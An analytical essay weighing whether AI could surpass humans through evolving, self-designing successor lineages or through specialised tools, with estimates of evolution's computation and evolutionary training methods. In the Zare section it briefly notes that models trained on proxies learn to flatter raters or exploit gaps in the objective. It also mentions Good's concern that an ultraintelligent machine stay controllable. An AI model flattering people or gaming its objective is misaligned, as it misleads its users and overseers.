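# Evolving successors or specialised tools: which could take machines past human intelligence

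## Two accounts of how machines might surpass people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people do with their minds. There are two competing accounts of how such systems could come to do that work better than people. In the first, generations of AI systems replace each other somewhat as species do, each better than the last and doing more of the work of building the next. In the second, people keep making specialised systems that each beat humans at a particular task and remain tools.

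Stockfish, a free chess program, is a clear example of a specialised system. It beats every human player but does nothing else. Its volunteer developers have to program each stronger version, because Stockfish cannot write code.

In the successor account, a company trains a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce new text, including computer code. The company then uses the model to write some of the software that will train its replacement and some of the worked examples the replacement will learn from. If the replacement is better at programming, it does a larger share of the work on the next model. AI companies already work partly this way, but people disagree about how far the process can go.

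### Better at each task, or better at all of them

Machines could surpass human intelligence in two senses. In the first, for every task there is some system that does it better than people, possibly a different system for each task. In the second, a single system does nearly every task better than people. The second would make the first very nearly true, but the first does not imply the second, just as a city can have a native speaker of every language without having one resident who speaks them all.

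Surpassing people one task at a time also covers only the tasks for which someone has built a system. To build one, somebody has to notice the task, pay for the system and find a way to tell good work from bad. People usually manage, if imperfectly, when they meet an unfamiliar job or several familiar ones in an unusual order, but a collection of specialised systems does not unless someone or something chooses among them and combines their results. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that a large enough set of specialised services might close much of that gap, but this needs a separate argument because it does not follow from a long run of wins at separate games.

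### What it takes to evolve

The successor account borrows its vocabulary from biology, so it helps to know what biologists count as evolution. Perhaps the most commonly cited summary, according to Godfrey-Smith (2007) in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, is by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ from each other (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change.

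A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and it can meet all three conditions for evolution: copying, variation and selection. Copies of the file are identical, but developers alter them, for example by training one further on legal documents and another on mathematics, or by blending the numbers of two models. They then test the results, keep some, and use those as the starting point for the next round.

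Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural as long as the correlation is there. A new AI model can likewise inherit in several ways. It may start from a copy of the old model's numbers. It may start from nothing and learn from the old model's outputs, which engineers call *distillation*. Or it may share only the code, data and engineering habits that produced its predecessor. A *lineage* is a system together with the descendants made from it or by it. A *generation* is a set of AI systems that gives way to a later set derived from it or built with its help.

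*Fitness* here means how many copies or descendants a variant leaves, for whatever reason, and does not measure quality. In one of Lewontin's examples, a mutant strain of the fungus *Neurospora*, abnormal mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) replace the normal ones, apparently by suppressing their replication. A model might likewise spread because it is cheap, because it flatters its users, or because a hospital has signed a ten-year contract for it.

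Fitness also depends on the setting. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put one molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a tube with the building blocks for more and an enzyme that copies RNA. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which were copied faster and took over. One mutant resisted a substance that slows copying. With the substance in the tube, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so from equal numbers the mutant would lead by about 1,450 to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, and the mutant had no advantage. For AI models, the setting is largely the *evaluator*, meaning the test, program or person that scores variants and so determines which survive.

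The 1970 version of the inheritance condition requires parents and offspring to resemble each other in reproductive success. Lewontin's 1985 restatement, which *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, requires them to resemble each other in their traits. An AI model and its successor can share traits but differ in reproductive success. For example, a model's skill at school mathematics may carry over intact to a successor that nobody adopts, because by then every rival product has the same skill.

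### Three processes under one name

Saying that AI systems "evolve" therefore settles rather little, since people use the word for three processes that work differently.

*Blind evolution* is change through undirected variation and differences in how much variants reproduce, with no designer choosing among them. It can happen with just two strains of bacteria in a flask of broth. Lewontin points out that if the strains divide at different speeds, selection happens even while food is plentiful and they don't compete for it.

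*Breeding* is evolution in which people set the criteria and decide which variants to keep and copy. The variants may still arise by chance, as when a pigeon breeder waits for a mutation to appear and keeps the bird that has it.

In *successor design*, AI systems design or train the next AI systems. Each variant is a deliberate attempt at improvement, and the process may not need a population of competing variants, because a system could design one good replacement and then give way to it. Successor design becomes *recursive self-improvement* when each improvement also increases the ability to make further ones.

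Much of the argument about AI successors confuses natural selection, selective breeding and design by the machines themselves. The enormous amount of computing needed to replay natural history is an objection to relying on blind evolution, but it matters little to a laboratory whose models write training code. Natural selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not people like the result, but this is a worry about breeding only to the extent that open competition takes the choice away from the breeders. Centuries of success in breeding heavier cattle are no evidence that a bred system could design a better one.

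Real cases mix the processes. If a model proposes ten changes to its successor and engineers pick two, the model's proposals are successor design and the engineers' choice is breeding. So it helps to ask separately, for any lineage, who or what makes the variants and who or what picks among them.

### The successor idea from Butler to Moravec

The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, who signed it "Cellarius". Butler argued that among machines "subservience to the use of man" had played the part that natural selection plays among animals and plants. People bred machines by keeping and improving the useful ones, which is how the watch descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He noted that machines already helped to make machines,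 though he expected people to keep assisting in the process. He still concluded that machines would one day hold supremacy, since more people every day spent their lives tending them, and he ended, half in jest, by calling for the destruction of every machine. The letter explains well how breeders can come to depend on what they breed, but it explains less well why dependence should turn into rule, since farmers depend on their cattle without being ruled by them.

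The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that, at his own working speed, about sixty people would need fifty years to write by hand a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He proposed instead to write a program that simulated a child's mind, and then to educate it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He thought it important that the human experimenter need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will cure it.

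Turing also considered both routes to superhuman performance. He hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he was unsure whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one would teach a child. He thought people should try both.

In the account given by Irving John Good, another British mathematician, the designer is a machine. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. His fuller version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (reproduced in History of Information's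 *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". He added the proviso that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

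This is recursive successor design. Good's definition requires the machine to surpass everyone at everything, but his argument relies only on its skill at designing machines. A specialised system that was superhuman at designing AI and hopeless at everything else would start the same loop. The two accounts are therefore less separate than they look, since a line of successors might begin with a specialised system.

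The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke offered a vaguer version on BBC-2 in 1964. He suspected that biological evolution was about over and that a mechanical evolution "thousands of times swifter" was beginning (transcribed in O'Toole 2026, *We Should Regard It as a Privilege To Be Stepping Stones*). In a 1968 radio interview, he called organic beings an intermediate stage (clip broadcast in Benningfield 2017, *Arthur C. Clarke*). Clarke did not explain in either passage who would produce the variants or choose among them, and without that the comparison of speeds has no definite meaning.

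The roboticist Hans Moravec was more explicit in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In passages collected on organism.earth, he expects machines to become able to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help", after which human culture could carry on from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. Moravec contrasts this successor design with Darwinian evolution, which he calls blind to the future, whereas people can choose a goal and accept losses on the way to it. But he also has human DNA losing an "evolutionary race" to the new machines, so his account also needs open competition between two kinds of inheritance, which nobody designs. Moravec (1998) recalls that the book predicted humanlike performance on ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years, which would be 2028.

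### Tools, agents and the breadth of a system

Specialised systems can be agents as well as tools, though people who expect them to surpass humans often assume that specialisation guarantees they will stay tools. A *specialised system* is an AI built for one task or a narrow family of tasks, while a *general model* is one trained model that handles many unrelated kinds of task. A *tool* produces an output when someone asks for it and pursues no goal of its own between requests, while an *agent* chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal. The first two terms describe breadth and the last two describe conduct, and every combination is possible.

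| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | A program that marks suspected tumours on a scan | A driverless taxi |
| General | A chat model that answers a question and stops | The same model at work on a week-long software project |

Stockfish can go in either cell of the upper row. On its own it is a tool, which takes a position, returns a move and stops. If a short program uses it to log on to a chess site, accept challenges and play all night to raise its rating, the combination is an agent, though no broader than before. A general model similarly becomes an agent when a developer connects it to a web browser, gives it a goal and feeds the result of each action back to it. Developers also train models specially for such work, but the step from tool to agent can be a few lines of code around an unchanged model.

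So a record of superhuman narrow systems is no evidence that AI systems will remain tools. Designing successors also doesn't strictly require agents, because engineers could use each model as a tool, one request at a time, and still have it do much of the work on the next one.

### What a realistic route would need

Either account could be coherent and still never come true. A realistic route needs a search that someone has the resources to run, improvements that later systems inherit, a reliable evaluator, and a loop of improvement that does not stall.

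A puzzle in Turing's paper shows how much the search method matters. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, and the only answer is 81. Drawing numbers at random, without recording past tries, takes 149 draws on average. Counting up from 51 takes 31 tries. Someone who sees that the answer must be a square can start with 64 and find it on the second try. Turing favoured a random element in learning because satisfactory solutions there are probably very numerous, and he was right that random search needs proportionally fewer tries as solutions become more common. How much searching a route requires therefore depends on how common good designs are and how much the searcher understands, and neither is known in advance for minds.

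Software files copy without error, but not every gain is stored in the file. What a model works out during a conversation is lost unless someone saves it, and a training trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. A variant that came first on a noisy test through luck will have ordinary descendants, however strictly the developers select. Lewontin describes a biological counterpart in which the fittest individuals carry two different versions of a gene and cannot pass that combination on to all their offspring, so selection continues without changing the population.

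Evaluation is easier in chess than in the rest of AI because the rules determine the winner immediately and with almost no effort. Butler's test was usefulness to people and Turing's was an experimenter's judgment, and both become harder to apply as the work exceeds the abilities of the people judging it. Turing expected a teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine. He also observed that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the number of them. By the same reasoning, a single pass or fail on a finished model provides at most one bit of information, though it takes an entire training run to obtain.

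Whether a loop of improvements stalls depends partly on how large each gain is relative to the one before. Turing compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough pile the disturbance grows. He was describing ideas that give rise to further ideas, and he admitted that the comparison was no argument, but it also fits improvements. Suppose that each gain in a system's ability makes possible a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is constant and less than 1, the gains die away, and their total approaches 1/(1 − *r*) times the first gain, which is twice the first gain when *r* is 0.5 and ten times when *r* is 0.9. The total grows without limit if *r* stays at 1 or above, and Good's explosion needs it to stay there even as the easy improvements run out. The specialised route doesn't depend on this, because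 people can build each system separately and continue for as long as there are tasks worth paying for and tests they trust.

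## What it would cost to repeat natural evolution on computers

One argument that machines can match human intelligence doesn't depend on a theory of what intelligence is. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight and fast computers, so they should be able to produce it too, by running the same process or finding a better one. Moravec compared our position to the time before aeroplanes, when birds, bats and insects already showed that things heavier than air can fly.

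In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the argument two premises: that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution can produce it, people can do so before long. "Before long" means within centuries, and he allows that a war or a decision to stop could prevent it. He adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who thinks evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck has to reject the first premise. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case. He does not conclude that machines will reach that level by evolving, since copying a brain in software or training a learning program might work sooner.

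The case for repeating evolution on computers depends mostly on the step from what evolution did to what people can do. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments for that step. The argument from difficulty is that if blind search solved the problem, it can't be extremely hard, so engineers will solve it by some method. The argument from computing power is that engineers will soon be able to run as much evolution as nature did and will get comparable results. The argument from difficulty needs independent grounds for optimism about engineers, and a person with enough of that optimism would not need evolution as evidence. The argument from computing power is easier to test, because much of it is arithmetic. Both arguments also assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

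### Luck that nobody could notice

Evolution's success in producing human-level intelligence on Earth doesn't show how likely that success was, because everyone who can ask the question lives somewhere that evolution succeeded. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Even if such intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it evolved on nearly every living planet. If success did take that much luck, an engineer who replayed the history of one planet would almost certainly get no human-level intelligence, and the estimates below would have to cover a vast number of planets.

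How much this weakens the existence argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of some kind. Since all of these observers see that evolution succeeded, they learn nothing from seeing it about how hard evolution was. The *self-indication assumption* adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Someone who began undecided would then consider easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. That would save the existence argument, but the same assumption requires anyone who gives even the slightest credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves to be certain of it. It is a weak basis for a forecast because it gives such strong conclusions about the universe from so little evidence.

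Other animals provide better evidence. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence arose in our own ancestry, so it cannot explain why octopuses are clever. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The crow lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, are also intelligent. Evolution therefore got from something like a worm's nervous system to a clever animal several times, which would be very surprising if doing so required extraordinary luck.

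Luck could still have played a part before or after that stretch. In slides on the same question, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or the step to it from an octopus or a chimpanzee is hard, or the wormlike ancestor happened to have a brain plan that extends unusually well. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, so their origin could have required any amount of luck. The fact that humans have no equals on Earth is weaker evidence for a hard final step, because the first species to reach that level tends to crowd out the others, as humans did with all the other hominids.

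The timing of evolution is also evidence of how much luck it needed. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled intelligence as the result of several "hard steps" in sequence, each expected to take longer than the whole period in which the planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*, so planets that complete them all tend to do so late. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, only about (4.5/5.6)^7 of the successful planets, or roughly 21%, would have finished as early as Earth did. With twenty, it would be about 1%. Earth's timing is therefore evidence against a long series of hard steps, but it can't exclude a few. The model also implies, with high confidence, that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees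 diverged.

The animal evidence makes it reasonable to suppose that a replay starting from simple nervous systems would not need luck at every turn, and all the cost estimates depend on that assumption. However, I don't think any of this proves premise two.

### Where the figure of 10^41 comes from

The usual estimate of evolution's computation comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it might take to train an AI that would transform the economy. One of her six yardsticks is the computation done in all animal brains since the first neurons. She multiplies a length of time by a rate of computation to get the total number of operations, meaning single additions or multiplications.

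Cotra takes the time to be about 600 million years, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. The rate depends mostly on nematodes, which are tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any moment, and Cotra assumes that each one's nervous system performs about 10,000 operations per second (the best-studied species has some 7,500 connections between neurons). Taking 10^21 worms gives 10^25 operations per second, or 10^41 operations over 10^16 seconds. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 operations per second would add only 7 × 10^24 operations per second, and for most of the period there were no humans. Uncertainty about the number of worms alone could move the estimate tenfold either way.

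Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead. They assigned 10^19 insects a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons each and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes from about one to about 10^10 operations per second, depending on the level of detail. They estimate that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. But multiplying their inputs gives a minimum of about 10^34, so the lower figure looks a thousand times too small. A year at 10^34 operations per second comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations, close to Cotra's total, while a year at the top of the range comes to about 3 × 10^51.

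Both counts leave out the environment the animals lived in. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that a program learning Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player, and that neurons likewise need something to respond to. The extra computation could be trivial or prohibitive. He puts the video game Minecraft at about 500 billion operations per second, far below 10^25, but a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might far exceed the power of any current supercomputer. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list objections of this kind and the size of each. Their table gives totals of 10^45 and 10^60 operations for two ways of simulating the whole Earth, the larger one molecule by molecule, and an increase of up to a millionfold for selection effects.

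Ahuja and Schmidt also propose upper limits slightly below Cotra's figure, at 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40. They say they converted the energy Earth received from the Sun into operations at the efficiency of a human body or brain. But Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Over 600 million years, that makes roughly 10^47 operations, about a million times their limits. They call their work a draft, and these lower figures deserve little weight unless the fuller calculation explains the difference.

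### Twenty years of growth, or 170 million years of energy

In September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model was about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10^14 times as large. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold every year, they would reach it in about 20 years, because 5^20 is roughly 10^14. If someone has since completed a run ten times larger, that would shorten the time by less than a year and a half.

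The trouble with this extrapolation is energy. A good AI chip today performs about 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 operations would need 10^29 joules. The world uses roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year from all sources, so the run would consume about 170 million years' worth. If chips became twice as efficient every two years for the whole 20 years, that would fall about a thousandfold, to 170,000 years' worth. Even a machine that somehow did each operation at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physics allows for erasing one bit of information, would use about half of the world's yearly energy. Fivefold annual growth in computing has depended on buying and powering more chips, and nobody can keep that up through a 10^14-fold increase.

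A faithful replay is therefore out of reach, but Shulman and Bostrom list several ways a less faithful one could use less computation. Engineers have electricity, so they don't need to evolve a metabolism. They can select for intelligence directly, whereas much of natural selection acted on things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and it often worked against bigger brains because they use energy and delay maturity. Engineers can also stop producing mutations that reliably kill, and arrange tests in order of difficulty so that the population doesn't get stuck. A short test may rank two candidates as well as simulating both their lives would. The environment can also be abstract, such as a world of theorems or simple games, since a copy of the Cambrian sea is unlikely to be the best place to evolve reasoning.

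Nobody knows how large these savings would be in total. Shulman and Bostrom say they could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Applying these three guesses to Cotra's figure gives very different estimates of the computation needed.

| Saving | Operations left | Years of fivefold growth | Energy at 10^12 operations per joule | Equivalent in world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
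| None | 10^41 | 20 | 10^29 joules | 170 million years |
| 10^5 | 10^36 | 13 | 10^24 joules | 1,700 years |
| 10^10 | 10^31 | 6 | 10^19 joules | 6 days |
| 10^25 | 10^16 | 0 | 10^4 joules | Under a nanosecond |

The fastest supercomputer of 2012 could do the computation in the last row in about one second. Decades of evolutionary computing have not produced a mind, so a reduction that large is hard to believe. A reduction of ten orders of magnitude would make the project much smaller but still enormous. The argument from computing power therefore depends almost entirely on how efficient the search is, and the history of life provides little evidence about that.

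Shortcuts that reduce the computation also change the kind of process it is. Natural evolution had no test for intelligence and didn't need one. An engineer who rewards intelligence directly has to write such a test and is then selectively breeding programs, and a good evaluator is hard to find. Another shortcut is to let a language model propose the changes, but then the variation is no longer blind.

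### Why gradients displaced random search

The most successful economy of all was to stop guessing which changes would help. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, give the standard rule for training one:

new α = α − γ × d*C*/dα

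Here α is any one parameter, *C* is the cost (how far the outputs are from the desired ones), and γ sets the size of the step. The slope d*C*/dα is how steeply the cost rises or falls as this parameter increases. The full list of slopes is the *gradient*. The backpropagation algorithm finds all of them by working backwards through the network from the error at the output. This takes about twice as much computing as running the network forwards, however many parameters there are. Finding the slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take a billion extra runs for a network with a billion parameters.

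*Evolution strategies* are a compromise in which the program makes *n* copies of the network, adds small random changes to all the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original network in a weighted average of the random directions, giving more weight to those that scored well. This method doesn't need a gradient, so it works even when the score has none, such as whether a finished program runs. But nearly all random directions in a large space are irrelevant. In a network with *d* parameters, *n* random directions capture on average only about *n*/*d* of the squared length of the gradient. With 30 copies and a billion parameters, that is three parts in a hundred million.

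Evolution strategies have worked on large language models, although by that arithmetic they ought to be hopeless, and few people tried them until recently. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used populations of just 30 to fine-tune, or further train, language models with up to several billion parameters. On one task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The evolution strategy did better on it than the usual reinforcement learning methods, which use gradients to make well-rewarded answers more likely.

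The likely explanation is that a trained model is an unusually good starting point for the search. It can already do arithmetic and write sentences, so many small changes will make it better at Countdown, and a random change has a fair chance of including some of them. The *n*/*d* calculation measures how well a search recovers one exact direction, which the search doesn't need to do here. Reinforcement learning is also a weaker competitor than it looks, because it gets only a score for the whole answer, which doesn't show which words contributed to it.

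Evolutionary search is harder to use for training a model from scratch. The models in these experiments had already learned from huge amounts of text by gradient descent, which corrects a model at every word. A network with random parameters produces gibberish, and its slightly altered copies produce gibberish of much the same quality, so their scores do little to guide the search. Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, did train language models from scratch by evolutionary search, but the models were small and the method relied on very large populations. Their result doesn't show that the method would be affordable for a model of commercial size.

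Evolution strategies are a form of breeding. People choose how to score the offspring, and all 30 merge into a single parent for the next round. The success of these methods suggests that undirected variation can help improve a model late in its development, but it offers little support for the idea that evolution could have produced the model without much computation in the first place.

### Digital organisms that stopped getting cleverer

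A few researchers have tried to start evolution in a computer and leave it alone. The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. Its organisms were short programs that copied themselves within a shared memory, competing for space and processor time, while the system introduced copying errors and removed old or faulty programs. Ray wrote only the first organism, which was 80 instructions long, and the rest evolved from it. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and some later exploited the parasites.

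Tierra rewarded copying, and short programs copy faster, so one lineage shrank to 22 instructions. The programs became very good at reproducing and at exploiting each other, but then important innovations stopped appearing. A longer program gained no advantage from being able to do something else, so there was no reason for anything like intelligence to evolve.

An experiment published in 2003 using Avida, a later system, provided a reason. The biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues gave extra processor time to organisms that could perform logical functions on numbers. The hardest of the nine functions needed at least 19 instructions. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the easier functions were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. This is good evidence that blind variation can build complicated things out of simpler ones that were useful on their own.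 It also shows how much the experimenters contributed, since they wrote the list of rewards and the organisms had little to gain from abilities not on it.

Tierra and Avida confirm that evolution works on digital substrates. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, also takes them as confirmation that it works there "with the same creative force as on biological ones", which goes well beyond the evidence. Life on Earth kept producing new kinds of organism for hundreds of millions of years, whereas these systems levelled off, perhaps because their worlds were too small and too simple. A richer world might keep evolution going for longer, but it would also take more computation to simulate, so Sempere's objection still applies.

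### The case for growing intelligence from the bottom up

Zare's own proposal responds to a real weakness of current training. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they train on a substitute, such as whether human raters like an answer. Models then learn to flatter the raters or exploit some other gap between the substitute and the goal. Evolution produced general intelligence without a written objective. Zare proposes a population of small units that vary at random and compete for a limited supply of computational energy, without gradients, human judges or rewards for pleasing anyone. Units that process data efficiently survive. The researcher designs the environment and leaves the units to adapt to it.

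Searching without a goal has some experimental support. Zare cites work by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who rewarded programs in a maze for behaving in new ways rather than for getting closer to the exit. In mazes where the obvious route was a dead end, rewarding novelty produced solutions that the direct approach missed. If the path to intelligence has many such dead ends, a search that aims directly at high test scores could get stuck, while a more wasteful search without a goal might not.

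Zare concedes that the rule for distributing energy is a designed selection criterion, but argues correctly that units can't cheat a human intention the rule was never meant to express. For the same reason, however, the units have no particular tendency to do anything people want, and this is the proposal's central weakness. Tierra's parasites, for example, broke no rule but were of no use to anyone. If researchers keep only the populations that turn out useful, they bring back a substitute for what they want, and the units can evolve to exploit it. Zare's framework also gives up gradients entirely, so it needs all the computation that random search requires. It remains a theoretical design, and its main predictions, such as the spontaneous appearance of analogical reasoning, have not been tested.

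Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, makes a narrower claim that is easier to check. A model that fits past data as well as possible will be wrong when the world changes unpredictably. The alternative is to keep a swarm of models and repeatedly add random mutations to their parameters. Most get worse, but when conditions change, one may happen to suit the new conditions, and the system can give more weight to whichever has been accurate lately. Kruijssen proves that, under stated assumptions, such a swarm accumulates less error than any single model in a changing environment. In simulations, a mutated model was the best after about 80% of the changes. The mechanism worked best when the mutations drifted at about the same rate as the environment.

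Kruijssen also proves that the mutations can't help when the environment stays the same. They can protect against change, but this requires running many models that are individually worse. The tests used artificial linear regression problems, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship with a modest number of coefficients. In a network with billions of parameters, a random mutation is far less likely to land near what the new conditions require, for the same reason that limits evolution strategies. A swarm might still suit a small forecasting model in a volatile market. Kruijssen's suggestion that such mutations may be a critical missing ingredient for more lifelike AI is speculation.

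Erden and Faltings think AI has borrowed from the wrong part of biology. In their view, gradient training resembles an older picture of evolution as a slow statistical adjustment of many small traits. They would rather borrow from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how genes direct the growth of a body and how the structure of that process shapes what evolution can change. Their main complaint is that a network trained on a new task tends to overwrite what it knew about the old one. Mixing stored examples into later training helps, but Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that this becomes impractical over a long life with millions of distinct situations. The objection is serious for a household robot that must keep learning for years, but less so for a lineage of models, because a company can train each generation afresh on old and new data together.

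Imitating biological development might do more to reduce the computing needed for the search. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, while the brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 connections. Evolution varied this far shorter recipe, in which one mutation can alter a whole region of the brain consistently, and left much of the detail to growth and learning. Engineers with a comparable recipe could search a much smaller space. Cotra doubts that researchers could find one quickly, because it would need less than a millionth as many parameters as ordinary networks use for the same amount of computing. She reasons that if such compact recipes were easy to find, researchers would already be using them, since they would save so much on training.

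## How fast a lineage improves when change is blind, learned or designed

The amount of computation an evolutionary search needs depends on how much each generation improves on the one before. Evolutionary biologists have an equation for that improvement that holds whether a program mutated at random, learned from experience or was designed by another program. The equation can't predict the speed of improvement without a model of where the changes come from, and two such models for AI appeared in 2026.

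### Selection and transmission

The American scientist George Price published the equation in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *z* is any trait that can be measured as a number, such as a test score. An individual's relative fitness, *w*, is the number of descendants it leaves divided by the average number. Δ*z* is the average change in the trait from the individual to its descendants. The first term, which Gardner calls selection, is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term, transmission, is the average of Δ*z* over all the parents, weighted by the number of descendants each leaves.

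Suppose a company has four models, two that score 40 on a test and two that score 60. It makes one new version of each weaker model and three of each stronger one, so relative fitness is 0.5 for the weaker models and 1.5 for the stronger. If each new version scores the same as its parent, the average rises from 50 to 55, because six of the eight new models score 60. Selection contributes all 5 points of that gain, and transmission contributes none. If each new version scores 8 points less than its parent, transmission contributes −8 and the average falls to 47, even though the company favoured its better models. If engineers make each new version score 8 points more than its parent, the average rises to 63.

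The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of every population and predicts nothing. Critics whom Gardner cites compare it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner defends it on the grounds that it defines selection exactly, which a model with more specific assumptions can't do. It also separates two kinds of improvement that can look identical from outside.

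Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that the transmission term is usually about zero for genes, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to what would be useful. A steady improvement in an organism therefore points to selection. Steady change in learned behaviour can have other causes. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five of the previous generation. In one version, singers of simple songs attracted more pupils. In another, pupils chose teachers at random but forgot details. In a third, pupils preferred singers of complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The three graphs of average complexity looked almost the same.

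Rising test scores across AI generations are ambiguous in the same way. The developers may have made many attempts and kept the best, or each attempt may have been better than its parent. The difference matters to a forecaster because selection can only choose among the variants produced.

### Fisher's theorem and its missing terms

If the trait in Price's equation is fitness itself, and descendants are exactly as fit as their parents, only the selection term is left. The result is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the form derived by the neuroscientist Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, it is:

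change in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness

Variance is never negative, so without mutation mean fitness can't fall. In the company's case, two models left one new version each and two left three, which makes the mean 2 and the variance 1. If the new versions reproduce as their parents did, mean fitness rises by 0.5 to 2.5, then to 2.8, and then by smaller and smaller amounts towards 3. It never passes 3, the fitness of the best models at the start, because selection can only spread the best variant that already exists.

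When new variants come from mutation, the transmission term returns. Suppose each new version has a probability *u* of being too damaged to leave descendants. Mean fitness in the next generation is then 2.5 × (1 − *u*), which is less than the original 2 whenever *u* is above one fifth. Mean fitness can therefore fall even when selection is working normally, if mutation lowers it more per generation than selection raises it.

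Strong mutation also changes which design wins. Harris treats fitness as the height of a hill and mutation as random steps across it. With ten traits and mutations about as large as the hill is wide, a population on a narrow hill grows at less than 1% of the rate at the summit, because most offspring land on the slopes. On a hill ten times as wide, it grows at about 61% of the summit rate. The wide hill therefore wins unless the narrow one is about 75 times as high. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. An AI design that works only with exactly the right settings would have the same disadvantage under random mutation, but a much smaller one if its designer knew which settings to leave alone.

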